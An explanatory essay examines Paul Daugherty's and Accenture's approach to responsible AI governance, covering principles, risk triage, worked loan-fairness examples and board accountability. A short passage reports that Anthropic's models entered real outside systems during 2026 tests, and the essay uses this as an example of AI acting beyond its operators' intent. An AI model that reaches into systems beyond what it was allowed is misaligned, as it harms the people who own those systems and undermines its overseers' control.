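# Paul Daugherty's case for responsible AI governance inside companies

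## What Daugherty means by responsible AI

Paul Daugherty is a technology executive who worked at Accenture, a consulting and technology services company, from 1986 until he retired in 2024. He came to run its technology business and became its Chief Technology & Innovation Officer in September 2023 (Consulting Magazine, 2023). Since about 2017 he has urged companies to adopt responsible AI, a loose business term for any effort to build and use artificial intelligence without doing harm. With H. James Wilson he wrote *Human + Machine* (2018, updated in 2024), a management book on AI, and *Radically Human* (2022), on how newer technology changes companies. He is now AI Advisory Chair at TPG, a private equity firm, according to *Paul Daugherty*, a profile on the website of Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute.

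Accenture sells consulting, managed services (running part of a client's operations), platforms and, increasingly, software, and its offerings include responsible AI. Its *Fact Sheet* reports revenue of $74.2 billion for the year to August 2026. In March 2024 Daugherty called helping companies set up their responsible AI foundations "a big area of our business right now". That August Accenture launched a responsible AI platform with Amazon's cloud division, and Amazon's *Accenture and AWS Collaborate to Help Organizations Scale Adoption of AI Responsibly* lists five offerings on it, from governance principles to monitoring. CIMdata reported that Daugherty kept a part-time advisory role at Accenture after he retired, and TPG's *Flywheel in Focus* (2025) describes the firm's investments in AI companies, including developers of large language models. He has therefore had a commercial interest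 in the advice he gives. The advice may still be good, but his definitions deserve a close look because they also affect what companies can sell as responsible AI.

### The definition

Daugherty defines responsible AI as intentional action to design, deploy and use AI so that it creates value and builds trust while guarding against its risks. He gave this definition in *What are Ethical AI and Responsible Technology?* (2024), an interview for CXOTalk, a series aimed at technology executives. He said he had spent a lot of time on the wording with Julie Sweet, Accenture's chief executive, and the company's general counsel, and that each word mattered.

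The word "intentional" in Daugherty's definition excludes good results that happen by luck. If a company's chatbot never misleads a customer but nobody there took steps to ensure this, the company has not practised responsible AI under this definition. Daugherty contrasted intentional action with action that is "ad hoc or incidental", and for the same reason he wants a standing compliance program.

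Daugherty includes value in his definition of responsible AI because some people regard responsible AI as a layer of control that stops others from doing things. He would measure success by the good outcomes a company creates. He gave the example of an insurer applying generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video) to underwriting, the work of deciding whom to insure and on what terms. Underwriting involves sensitive data and heavy regulation. It was also limiting the insurer's growth, so a tool that did the job properly would let the company write more policies.

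Trust is harder to define. It is a state of mind in customers and employees, and a company can have it without deserving it. If a faulty model rejects an insurance applicant who never learns that a model was involved, the applicant may still trust the insurer. In such a case, only the last element of the definition, risk, can apply, and Daugherty does not specify whose risks count. When a viewer asked why anyone should care about ethical AI, he began with "material damage to your company, not to mention other consequences". His example was a lender whose algorithm discriminates by race or gender, which surely harms the borrowers first.

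In the written version that Accenture publishes, an enterprise creates value and builds trust *by* protecting against AI's risks. Read strictly, this makes protection a means to the other two. When speaking, Daugherty put it more loosely and treated value, trust and the avoidance of risk as things to pursue side by side. The looser reading is better because, on the strict one, a company has no reason to prevent a harm that doesn't hurt its business and that nobody will notice.

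### Seven principles and five elements of trust

This definition is general, so Accenture adds detail with seven principles, each explained in a line or two. It applies them to its own systems and to its work with clients, partners and suppliers. Daugherty's insurer can serve as an example of how they apply.

Under "human by design", a company should understand how a system affects people and manage the effects. For the insurer, those people include applicants and the underwriters, whose jobs change. Daugherty goes further and speaks of deploying AI to maximise human potential. "Fairness" means that models should treat all groups equitably and the company should act against bias. Accenture's short version does not define equitable treatment. The insurer might try to accept the same share of applicants from every group or to make mistakes equally often in every group, but a model that meets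 one of these targets will often miss the other.

Accenture combines transparency, explainability and accuracy into a single principle, though they are different things. Transparency means disclosing that AI is in use. Explainability means that people can understand how the system reached its output. Accuracy means that the output is right. The insurer could tell every applicant that a model had scored them and still be unable to explain the score.

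"Safety", the broadest principle, means evaluating potential concerns and acting to reduce harm when deploying AI. "Accountability" means having documented governance structures with clear roles and responsibilities, so that someone is responsible for preventing the model from refusing the wrong people. The sixth principle combines compliance, data privacy and cybersecurity, so the insurer must obey the law, keep applicants' records private and protect the system from attack. The last principle, "sustainability", means considering AI's impact on the planet and reducing it.

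Daugherty and Wilson had drawn up a shorter list in their second book. Accenture's *Radically Human* (2025), a web summary of the 2022 book, gives five essentials of trust: humanity, fairness, transparency, privacy and security. All five reappear among the seven principles, with privacy and security now sharing a place with legal compliance. The book's list has no separate entries for safety or accountability. Daugherty and Wilson treat sustainability, including the carbon emissions from training AI models, as a separate dimension on which companies compete, alongside talent, trust and customer experience.

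Between the book and the seven principles, the emphasis shifted somewhat from how a company appears to how it runs itself. A customer might look for humanity, fairness, transparency, privacy and security in a product, but most customers will never see the documented roles and legal compliance that an auditor looks for in an organisation. The shift suits a company that wants to turn principles into procedure.

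Daugherty told CXOTalk that it hardly matters whether a company has "six or seven or eight" principles. He said they may vary with culture and country because ethics and responsibility "aren't necessarily absolutes", although some foundations are universal. Asked about responsible AI in September 2025, he named fairness, privacy, security and explainability, and said that everybody agrees on the principles.

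### When the principles conflict

People can easily agree on the qualities AI systems should have when they don't have to choose between them. In September 2021 Daugherty signed a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, which was then preparing a framework for managing AI risk. In the attached comments, Accenture urged the agency to explore the "inherent contradictions" between the qualities it wanted in AI systems, and gave explainability and privacy as an example of two that can conflict (Daugherty, 2021, *Comments to National Institute of Standards and Technology*).

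Suppose a regulator requires the insurer to publish a detailed account of its underwriting model, including the data that trained it and the type of algorithm it uses. This would help outsiders understand the model, but according to the comments, it would also make it much easier for an attacker to reconstruct a working copy of the system, which is called model extraction. Without those details, the attacker is limited to a "black-box" attack, which uses only the inputs and outputs that anyone can observe and succeeds less often. Model extraction steals the model without taking the applicants' records, but privacy is lost if whoever holds the copy can use it to work out facts about the people in the training data.

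The conflict is real but narrower than the letter suggests. It arises when a company must disclose a model's inner workings to everyone. Telling one applicant which facts counted against her reveals far less, and the company can show an auditor the rest in confidence. The argument also suits any business that would rather disclose nothing. Accenture asked NIST to address how organisations should weigh such trade-offs, and Accenture's own seven principles are not ranked. An insurer that follows them should both be transparent and protect privacy, but it must decide for itself how much of one to give up for the other.

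A second observation in the letter is that a company can use a biased model fairly or an unbiased model unethically. For example, an insurer's model might overstate the risk that younger customers will miss payments. The bias need not hurt anyone if the insurer knows about the error and corrects for it, or uses the scores only to decide whom to offer a payment plan. A face recognition system that works equally well on every group, however, could help a government identify peaceful protesters. Accenture even suggested that it may be unethical *not* to use a biased model if the alternative performs worse.

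The 2021 comments therefore sensibly conclude that checking the model is not enough, and that guidelines should also cover the application that uses the model, the business process that uses the application, and the setting in which all of it operates. This is hard to reconcile with Accenture's later fairness principle, under which all *models* should treat all groups equitably. By the 2021 reasoning, meeting that principle is neither necessary nor sufficient for a company to act fairly.

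### Is technology neutral?

Daugherty also holds a stronger version of the view that use matters more than the model. A viewer of the 2024 interview asked whether ethics lies in how people use a technology and not in the technology itself. "Technology is neutral", he answered, and it makes no sense to blame it. His example was synthetic video, which is AI-generated footage of a person. Accenture had worked with a museum in India that was exhibiting a dead artist's work. At the family's request, it used photographs and footage from the artist's life to recreate him on video, explaining his own art. Daugherty found the result moving, but said the same technology can produce deepfakes of an opponent for a political campaign. He concluded that society should rely on education and on guardrails around use, and gave this as one reason he had opposed a proposed ban on foundation models, the large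 general-purpose models on which such tools run.

The standard reply comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) that the design of a thing can settle questions of power before anyone decides how to use it. One of his examples is the mechanical tomato harvester developed by University of California researchers. The machine was so expensive that only large farms could use it profitably. Many small growers left the business, and many farm workers lost their jobs. People used the harvester as its designers intended, and the harm to small growers followed from the kind of machine it was.

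The same applies to synthetic video. A developer can build a tool that blocks depictions of living politicians, requires evidence of consent, or labels its output as artificial. A developer can also build one without these safeguards. Either tool could recreate the artist for the museum, but the deepfake would be much easier to make with the second. Daugherty's example shows that one technique has good and bad uses, but not that every way of building it is equally acceptable.

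Daugherty and Winner disagree partly over the word "neutral". If Daugherty means that software cannot bear blame and that people must answer for what it does, Winner has no need to object. Daugherty's insistence on human accountability requires only this modest claim. If he means that values enter only when software is used, he contradicts himself, because his definition of responsible AI covers design as well as use. In the same interview, he also asked whether an inclusive team would really produce racially biased AI. That question makes sense only if the people who build a system influence how it turns out. The modest claim is the better reading because it fits the rest of what he says.

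### Responsible AI and AI alignment

Responsible AI, as Daugherty uses the term, is a practice of organisations, while AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intended for it. A company can manage either one and fail at the other. A video generator that does exactly what its user wants is aligned with that user, even if the user is making a deepfake. A company with clear roles, trained staff and sound principles may still be running a system that pursues its assigned goal by means nobody wanted.

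None of Accenture's seven principles mentions a system's goals. The safety principle is broad enough to cover them, but Accenture describes the dangers it lists as possible results of AI's *misuse*: bias, "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact), the displacement of workers and cyberattacks. This is wrong for hallucinations, because a model can give a false answer to a careful person who asks an honest question.

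Daugherty's view of the current technology probably helps explain the gap. In September 2025, in CXOTalk's *AI Reality Check*, he said that artificial general intelligence was "far, far, far" off and that talk of it was partly hype. He complained that the term has no agreed definition, and took it to mean general-purpose AI that can exceed anything a human can do. He acknowledged that some eminent people he respects thought it was close or already here, but he disagreed with them. He thought the field had focused too much on large language models and on making them bigger, and that further progress would also require other kinds of AI, particularly symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. He expected businesses to need five or even ten years to absorb what language models could already do.

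Models have advanced a great deal since then, so the forecast's date matters. It also sets a very high bar, exceeding people at everything, and a system that falls well short of that can still act in ways its operators did not want.

That happened in 2026, when Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, disclosed that its models had entered real outside systems during tests. This case doesn't fit well with the picture of a neutral tool and a good or bad user. In the deepfake case, the tool does what the user wants, and the user is the problem. Here the users were testers with a legitimate purpose, and the problem was what the models did while carrying out the task. Daugherty could rightly answer that people trained the models and set up the tests, so Anthropic remains accountable. But a reviewer who judged these systems by their intended use, which was testing, would have seen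 little to worry about. To catch the danger beforehand, the reviewer would have had to study how the models behave.

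## How a company turns principles into a working program

In the 2024 CXOTalk interview, Daugherty said that when he asked rooms full of companies who had defined principles, almost everyone raised a hand, but far fewer could point to a program for applying them. He said such a program has four parts: principles, policies and processes, tools and data, and culture and training. These closely match the four "pillars" of a framework Accenture described in the comments attached to Daugherty's 2021 letter to NIST.

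| Daugherty's part (2024) | Pillar in the NIST letter (2021) | What a bank might do |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Principles & Governance | Commit to fair lending and name who decides what that means |
| Policies and processes | Risk, Policy & Control | Require a review before any lending model goes live |
| Tools and data | Technology & Enablers | Use software that compares the model's errors between groups |
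| Culture and training | Culture & Training | Teach loan officers when to question a score |

The main difference is in the first row, where the 2021 pillar includes roles and responsibilities, while Daugherty's spoken version mentions only principles. The older wording is better because a principle that no one is responsible for tends to be published but not put into practice.

Policies and processes are the main way to put principles into practice, provided they are compulsory. A team with a deadline will put off a voluntary fairness check because a missed deadline hurts the team more directly than a model that wrongly refuses a stranger. A mandatory control keeps the model out of use until a reviewer who did not build it signs off. The sign-off leaves a record of who approved what and why. This record also helps with maintenance, because the people who build models change jobs and their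 successors need to know what data trained a model and what it was for. A company with three models can keep track in a spreadsheet, but one with hundreds needs a system. Controls still take time, and staff will learn to avoid reviews if the company requires a full one for every trivial tool.

Accenture's later version, *From compliance to confidence* (2024), has five steps: governance and principles, risk assessment, systematic testing, ongoing monitoring, and a last step that covers the workforce, sustainability, privacy and security. The 2021 comments included monitoring only as a detail, with a recommendation to watch for bias after deployment and for drift, the change in a model's performance as the world moves away from the data it learned from. The 2024 version makes monitoring a separate step with a dedicated office, some of whose staff watch for problems in real time. Training no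 longer has its own heading and appears under several of the others.

### Three questions for a bank

Daugherty reduces the program to three questions. Can the company list every use of AI? Does it know the risk of each one? Has it documented and carried out the measures that reduce those risks? The order matters because a company can't assess a system it hasn't listed.

A bank that uses a model to score personal loan applications and refuses applicants whose risk looks too high can easily list that model in its AI inventory. It is harder to list uses that nobody thinks of as AI projects, such as a feature a supplier has added to the customer database, or an employee regularly pasting company data into a public chatbot. When a viewer asked Daugherty about AI from third parties, he said that companies should look closely at what their suppliers do but still apply their own framework, because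 the result also depends on the company's data and how it connects the systems. The bank's inventory therefore has to include the AI it buys as well as its own models.

Accenture's *Developing a Federal AI Standards Engagement Plan*, a 2019 submission to NIST, had already recommended an inventory for security reasons. It advised companies to find out which business processes used AI and where the systems were "black boxes", then to ask whether each model supported a critical operation and whether outsiders could feed it inputs. The bank could use the same list for security and governance. For the scoring model, it would want to record at least the owner, the supplier, the data and the decisions that depend on the score.

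Daugherty next wants companies to assess the risk of each use against something like NIST's framework or the EU's AI Act. The 2021 comments recommended starting with a "risk triage", which sorts uses into low and high risk, with a different process for each. Accenture suggested asking how many people a use might affect and how long the effects would last. The bank's loan model, for example, might be used on 50,000 applicants a year, and a refusal could leave someone without a car for work or paying a higher rate elsewhere for years. That would make the model high-risk, while a tool that suggests meeting times to a few hundred employees would be low-risk.

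These two questions leave out severity. Accenture's *How Public Safety Leaders Can Build Trust in AI Agents* gives the example of an AI agent (a system that can pursue a goal and use tools with some independence) that helps decide whether to release people from custody. The agent recommends releasing a dangerous person because the case is unlike anything it has seen. Such an agent might handle few cases, and one bad release could do irreversible harm within a day. Accenture offered its triage questions only as examples, so a company can and should add one about severity.

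In Europe, the law already sorts a bank's AI systems by risk. Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) explain in *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* that the AI Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk because of their purpose, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The three work for France's financial supervisor, but their discussion paper is not its official position.

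The third question concerns mitigation. Removing race, sex and other sensitive fields from the data was long the standard approach in finance, but Chhun and colleagues consider it largely obsolete because AI models can reconstruct the missing information from other fields. The bank also has repayment records only for people it lent to, so it has little evidence about the kind of applicant it used to refuse. It might therefore compare the model's errors between groups, have an employee re-examine refusals near the threshold, and lend to a small random sample of applicants it would normally turn down. It needs to put someone in charge of each measure and keep evidence that the measure was carried out.

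A bank could do all this, answer yes to all three of Daugherty's questions, and still have an unfair model, because the third question covers only whether the bank carried out the mitigation, not whether it worked. Monitoring should therefore be a separate step. If the bank starts advertising to students, its applicants will be younger than the people in the model's training data, and its scores may become less reliable for them. Defaults take months or years to appear, so the bank also has to watch for changes in who applies and who gets refused. Someone needs the authority to suspend the model when the numbers look wrong.

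AI agents make this harder. Accenture warns that their behaviour can change over time in ways people can't predict, and that existing governance models are poorly equipped for it. An agent's risk rating at approval may be out of date six months later, so the bank would have to repeat the triage.

### Accenture's own program

Daugherty said that Accenture runs responsible AI as a compliance program, like its programs against money laundering and corruption. By March 2024 the company had been working on it for three years. The first steps, which he did not specify exactly, had taken 15 months. Some clients had by then spent a year or 18 months on their own programs. If a large company that sells this work needed more than a year for the first steps, others would be unwise to wait until a legal deadline is close.

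The program's four elements correspond to the first four of the five steps. Accenture says it also introduced standards for buying AI, built controls into its systems, and made ethics and compliance training mandatory for the 30,000 employees most directly involved with AI. A team from legal, security, procurement, human resources and other departments designed the program. In 2024 Accenture reported that it had screened thousands of AI uses over the previous year and carried out detailed risk assessments.

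All of this is Accenture's own account, and most of it describes effort. Accenture doesn't say how many uses it changed or stopped after screening, which would be a better measure of the program's effect.

Anti-corruption compliance is a useful comparison for the procedural side of responsible AI, since both need records, training, checks on suppliers and a way to escalate problems. But an officer who checks a lending model for fairness has to choose between conflicting definitions, as Accenture found when it tried to build a tool for the job, whereas the definition of a bribe is fairly settled.

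### The 2018 fairness tool

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist with a background in social science, became Accenture's first head of responsible AI in January 2017. In April 2018, researchers spent five days on a prototype for the company and described it in the Alan Turing Institute's *Data Study Group Final Report*. Chowdhury presented the resulting three-part tool in London that June.

In the first part, the user chooses the sensitive fields, and the tool measures how closely each is tied to the other fields. Insurance Journal gave the example of race and postcode: if the two are closely related, ignoring race won't remove its influence from a model that uses postcodes. The tool's measure is mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one field tells you about another. For fields X and Y, the formula is:

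I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) · p(y) ) ]

Here p(x) is the share of people with value x in the first field, p(y) is the share with value y in the second, and p(x, y) is the share with both. The sum covers every combination of values. If the fields are unrelated, p(x, y) equals p(x) times p(y), so each fraction is 1, each logarithm is 0, and the total is 0.

Suppose a town has two racial groups of equal size and two postcodes, with 80% of one group living in the first postcode and 80% of the other in the second. The four combinations of race and postcode then have shares of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. If race and postcode were unrelated, each share would be 0.25. With logarithms to base 2, the mutual information is about 0.28, on a scale that in this case runs from 0 to 1. At that value, someone who knew only an applicant's postcode could still guess the applicant's race correctly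 four times out of five.

Mutual information only measures the link between two fields. Removing that link takes a separate step, so Insurance Journal was wrong to report that the technique "essentially eliminates the bias". This part of the tool also compares fields in pairs, so it can miss two fields that reveal little separately but a lot together.

Accounts of the second part differ. Chowdhury and Mulani, in *Auditing algorithms for bias*, say it compares the model's errors between groups and then evens them out, to a degree the user chooses. In the technical paper attached to Accenture's 2019 submission, the tool instead checks whether groups have different chances of a favourable outcome, and whether a second model can predict an applicant's gender from all the other fields together. It then alters those fields so that they reveal less about gender. The paper warns against removing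 every trace of gender, because accuracy can fall a lot.

The third part moves the score threshold between a yes and a no to equalise the false positive rate, which is the share of people the model flags among those it should not flag. The tool shows the effect on accuracy or cost, and the user decides how far to go.

### What a correction costs

The bank's loan model shows why that decision is difficult. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 800 would repay and 200 would default. The bank refuses everyone the model flags as a likely defaulter. The model flags 160 of the defaulters but also 160 of the good borrowers. It is right about 800 of the 1,000 applicants, or 80%, and its false positive rate is 160 out of the 800 good borrowers, or 20%.

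Suppose a second group has 800 applicants who would repay and 100 who would default, and the model flags 80 of each. The false positive rate in this group is only 10%, so an applicant who would repay is twice as likely to be refused in the first group as in the second.

The bank can fix this by loosening the threshold for the first group. The model then wrongly refuses only 80 good borrowers, which lowers the rate to 10%, but it catches only 70 defaulters. It classifies 720 good borrowers and 70 defaulters correctly, so accuracy falls to 79%.

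The change lowers accuracy by only one percentage point but roughly doubles the cost of the model's errors in the first group. The bank now lends to 80 more people who will repay and 90 more who won't. In the credit data that the Turing group used, approving a bad risk costs five times as much as refusing a good one. By that measure, the errors cost 360 units before the change (160 refusals plus 40 bad loans at five each) and 730 after it. Accenture's technical paper describes this part of the tool as displaying cost, which is sensible, and reports that some corrections saved the bank money in its own test.

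The 90 extra borrowers who default may not benefit either. Chhun and colleagues point out that European consumer credit rules mainly protect people from loans they can't repay, while the AI Act focuses more on creditworthy people who get refused. With the looser threshold, fewer creditworthy people are refused, but more people get loans they can't repay.

The bank could also equalise the rates by wrongly refusing more good borrowers in the second group, which would help nobody. Chowdhury acknowledged this limit in *Accenture Working On 'AI Fairness Tool'*, telling CRN that "there's still bias" after the correction, but that it looks the same for every group.

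Two people using the same tool on the same model could also disagree about whether it has a serious problem, depending on how they define a false positive. In the example, it is a good borrower whom the bank refuses. When Chowdhury explained the tool to Joshua New in *5 Q’s for Rumman Chowdhury, Global Lead for Responsible AI at Accenture*, she used the term for a person who gets a loan and shouldn't have. By her definition, the original model was already fair, because 20% of the defaulters in each group got loans (40 of 200 in the first group and 20 of 100 in the second). Loosening the threshold raises the first group's figure to 65%.

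The original model also passes other tests. In both groups, half of the people it flags would default, so a flag means the same thing for both groups. The Turing report calls this "predictive parity", a name Chowdhury gave to equal error rates. The bank approves 68% of the first group and 82% of the second, which satisfies a common rule of thumb that one group's approval rate should be at least 80% of the other's.

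The gap in wrongful refusals comes from the difference in default rates. The report includes a formula from the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova that shows how:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × share of defaulters caught

Here p is the share of the group that would default, and PPV is the share of flagged people who would. The model catches 80% of defaulters in both groups and has a PPV of 50% in both. In the first group, p is 20%, and the formula gives a false positive rate of 20%. In the second group, p is one in nine, and the formula gives 10%. As long as default rates differ, an imperfect model like this one can't have the same catch rate, PPV and false positive rate across groups, even with better software.

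### What happened to the tool

The tool was in beta testing in 2018, and Accenture's *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) reports a pilot with Allied Irish Banks. It is unclear whether Accenture still sells the tool as a separate product. The company's more recent announcements describe broader platforms, including the 2024 platform with Amazon. Microsoft's *Accenture champions responsible AI* (2025) describes another, which tracks the safety, accuracy and performance of generative AI applications.

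The change of emphasis makes sense. Chowdhury told Axios, in *New tools are making artificial intelligence more fair*, that the 2018 tool worked best on classification models, which sort cases into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". A chatbot that advises borrowers has no single threshold to move. Chhun and colleagues write that bias tests for traditional models can't be applied directly to generative AI, although other methods exist. But banks still use scoring models, so the older problem remains.

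In the United States, the legal pressure to look for unintended discrimination has weakened. Accenture's tool drew on disparate impact, a doctrine under which a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes federal fair-lending rules, removed this test from its credit regulation, according to its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. Consumer Finance Monitor reported in 2026 that fair-housing groups and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, had sued to overturn the change. An American bank that follows Daugherty's advice may therefore be checking for something this regulation no longer forbids, and it will need other reasons to continue.

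### What no tool can settle

When a bank refuses someone a loan, it never learns whether that person would have repaid, so it can't directly observe wrongful refusals, the error that matters most to a good borrower. It can't directly measure the rate of loans wrongly granted either, though the Turing report suggests it can. The bank can count the defaulters it lent to, but to calculate the rate it also needs to know how many of the people it refused would have defaulted. The invented example works only because it stipulates whether each applicant would have repaid. A real bank has to estimate this or run an experiment like the random sample of loans.

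The same gap affects the most encouraging result from the tool's launch. In a demonstration with German credit data, making the model fairer also made it more accurate. The technical paper calls this "welcome but unexpected" and promises further work. According to the Turing report, the data record whether each of 1,000 applicants got a loan, but not who repaid. If so, "more accurate" means closer to the lender's past decisions, which may have been unfair.

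The tool also struggled to correct for several sensitive fields at once. Initial tests suggested that this damaged the predictions too much, so the user had to choose the most important field. A bank that corrects for gender may leave a disparity by age, and a woman under 30 may face a disadvantage that separate checks for gender and age don't reveal. The designers also left out counterfactual fairness, which means that an applicant would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. Testing for it requires a model of cause and effect, which they judged too slow and too specialised for ordinary company teams. That is a fair practical reason, but it means that the kinds of unfairness the tool could find depended partly on convenience.

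Accenture acknowledged these limits. Its technical paper concludes that "fairness cannot be decided solely by a tool", and its 2019 submission warned against turning assessments into a checklist for ethics. But the company has not always followed that warning. In 2024, it cited as an example of progress a manufacturer whose staff now complete their AI ethics checklist in half the time. The staff may have become better at spotting problems, but the time saved doesn't show that they have.

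Someone at the bank therefore has to decide whether to accept 90 more bad loans to avoid wrongly refusing 80 good borrowers. That decision falls to the tool's "user", who in practice may be a data scientist. Chowdhury thought such decisions were too much responsibility for an engineer and wanted guidance from senior leaders. Chhun and colleagues likewise argue that the institution as a whole should make the choice, set explicit objectives and document its reasons. In Daugherty's terms, the threshold is a matter for policy, and the bank should settle who has the authority to set it before anyone uses the software.

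## Who should answer for AI, and why a company would bother

Daugherty would place that authority near the top of the company. In the 2024 CXOTalk interview, a viewer asked him whether the board, the chief executive, the chief information officer or nobody in particular should be responsible for AI. He answered that every level has some responsibility, but that leaders need to learn first, more so with AI than with any earlier technology. Nobody used to talk about "responsible cloud" or responsible mobile phones, he said, because those technologies had less power to affect people. At that year's Davos meeting, Accenture replaced its usual panels with closed workshops where small groups of chief executives and other leaders studied AI.

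Accenture runs its own program along these lines. A Chief Responsible AI Officer oversees it, and the chief executive and general counsel sponsor it. The company regularly reports the program's progress to the board's audit committee, the directors who oversee accounts and internal controls. The audit committee matters because the steering committee below it includes the technology chief and the head of data and AI, whose jobs also depend on AI's commercial success.

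Directors can challenge these people only if they understand the subject, so Daugherty is right that they should learn early. Many boards don't recruit for that knowledge. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) of about 600 directors of US public companies, 81% rated a fit with the board's culture as very important in their next board member, but only 27% said the same of specialised expertise in areas such as AI or cybersecurity.

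Daugherty also rejects outright the excuse that the AI was to blame. He described a company, which he didn't name, that had used this excuse after a bad outcome. He said that somebody designed that system, somebody chose to use it, and the company had to make sure it worked. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after booking, and the airline denied that it was liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal ordered it to pay him about C$800.

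That makes the company answerable, but leaves open who inside it should be. Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports on a survey that asked 514 corporate security chiefs. Depending on company size, 15% to 19% said no single executive was accountable. In companies with revenue of $10 billion or more, the most common owner was a chief AI officer, at only 22%.

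Making the board formally responsible doesn't solve this either. IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) presents a survey of 3,221 executives at large employers in Europe and the Middle East, and Choi Hyo-kyung (2026) gives more of the results in a Korean-language report for iNews24. Of the executives surveyed, 98% said responsibility for AI risk was formally assigned at board level. But when asked who should answer if an AI agent caused harm, only 17% chose the most popular option, the chief information or technology officer. Four in five said that an AI incident had reached the board or top executives in the past year, and only 40% of those companies had changed their governance in response. Not every incident calls for a new policy, but reporting incidents to the board achieves little if the directors don't act on the reports.

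### The people who direct the machines

Daugherty expected AI to create three groups of jobs below the executive level. He, Wilson and Nicola Morini-Bianzino named them in *The Jobs That Artificial Intelligence Will Create* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2017), and *Human + Machine* connects them to responsible AI in the chapter *Rearing Your Algorithms Right*. "Trainers" teach systems how to behave. *Will your kids be ready for these jobs* (Fox, 2018) lists five such jobs from the book, including "empathy trainer" and "data hygienist". In an article for Dell, Codrea-Rado describes "explainers" as people who explain AI to business leaders, and "sustainers" as people who check that it runs as intended, ethically and within the rules.

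At the bank with the loan model, a trainer might correct errors in the data. An explainer would tell the responsible executive why the model refuses so many good borrowers in one group. A sustainer would notice that an influx of students had made the scores less reliable, and would need the authority to suspend the model.

Daugherty also dislikes the phrase "human in the loop", which describes a person checking or approving what an AI system produces. He thinks it gets the relationship backwards, because it suggests a large machine that occasionally involves a person. He prefers "human orchestration", where people control the system and it adds to what they can do, although he admitted that he needed a catchier name. For example, he would have a company that handles insurance claims redesign the whole process around what people and machines each do best, rather than automate one step and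 have an employee check the results.

His worry about checkers is justified. Suppose an insurer asks one employee to approve 400 automated decisions in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds for each, without breaks, and the employee will soon learn that agreeing is quicker than objecting. When a bad decision gets through, the company can blame the employee, which is hardly better than blaming the AI, since the employee had no say in the design.

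Outsiders can check human approval, an advantage Daugherty overlooks. An auditor can count how many decisions the employee overturned, whereas a company could call almost any arrangement "orchestration". Good direction also won't catch every mistake, so the bank needs reviewers with enough time and authority to reverse a refusal, as well as a senior person to set the threshold. AI agents may act too fast for anyone to approve each step, which makes the power to stop them more important. In the IBM survey, according to Choi, 29% of executives wanted the authority to halt agents immediately across the whole company.

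### When a supplier built the AI

Responsibility is harder to assign when one company builds a model and another uses it. Daugherty told CXOTalk that the makers of foundation models don't provide responsibility and trust "out of the box", but added, "That's not their job, though." He thinks any organisation that uses a model must provide them itself. He compared AI to earlier devices that could cause harm if people misused them.

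The comparison with devices weakens Daugherty's case, because a manufacturer answers for faulty brakes even though the driver answers for speeding. The deploying company controls how it uses a model, and the maker can't foresee every such use. But the maker controls the model's training and the tests before release, which the bank may be unable to inspect. If the bank bought an agent that behaved as recklessly as Anthropic's models did in the 2026 tests, it could restrict the agent's access but probably couldn't retrain it. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on them.

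Daugherty's division of labour suited his employer, Accenture. He said it was the largest partner of most of the companies building the models, and it earned money by adding what those companies left out. Many buyers were unprepared. In an Accenture survey from early 2024, only 43% of companies acquiring AI models had robust purchasing controls, such as regulatory checks and outside audits.

A better rule would make the bank answer fully to the applicant, who has no dealings with the model's maker, and make the maker answer to the bank for faults in the model. Executives haven't settled on such a rule. In the IBM survey, only 20% thought deployer and supplier should share liability in proportion when AI causes serious damage.

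### The business argument

Executives need a reason to take all this on, and Daugherty offers a commercial one. When a viewer asked how he balances profit against responsible AI, he replied: "I don't really see a conflict." Across his interviews, the argument has three premises:

1. A company that doesn't govern its AI will sooner or later have a serious failure.
2. Such a failure destroys trust.
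3. Lost trust costs the company more than governance would have.

If all three are true, a company that wants to make money should govern its AI.

For large companies, the first premise is plausible. Suppose each ungoverned use of AI has a 0.5% chance of failing seriously in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure among n uses that year is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. For a company with 200 uses, that chance is 63%. A company with five uses has only a 22% chance over ten years, and might decide to accept the risk.

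Daugherty's "inevitable" failure has to be one that comes to light, but a failure can seriously harm people without anyone noticing. The bank's wrongful refusals, for example, could continue for years without producing anything the company would call an incident.

On the second premise, Daugherty says that companies can now lose trust faster because they use more sensitive data in more personal ways. In the interview, he discussed Wendy's, the restaurant chain, which faced a public outcry in 2024 over planned dynamic pricing. He thought the chain had meant to offer some customers better value and saw lessons for how it communicated such plans. The outcry came before anyone had paid a changed price, so a company can sometimes protect trust with publicity instead of better conduct.

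The people a system harms may also be different from the people whose trust the company needs. If a government buys face recognition software to identify peaceful protesters, the protesters have good reason to distrust the supplier, but the government is the customer and may be happy with the product. Daugherty does include employees and communities among those whose trust matters, and employees or journalists can tell customers about harm to outsiders, but this protects outsiders only if somebody discovers the harm.

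The third premise depends on how much a failure costs the company. Governance pays for itself when:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Here p₀ is the yearly chance of a serious failure without governance, p₁ is the chance with it, L is what the failure would cost the company, and C is the yearly cost of governance. Suppose a program costs $2 million a year and cuts the chance from 10% to 4%. If a failure would drive away customers and cost $50 million, the program prevents an average of $3 million in losses a year, which is more than it costs. If the customers can't leave, the same failure might cost the company only $20 million, though it would hurt just as many people. The program would then prevent an average of $1.2 million in losses a year, which is less than it costs.

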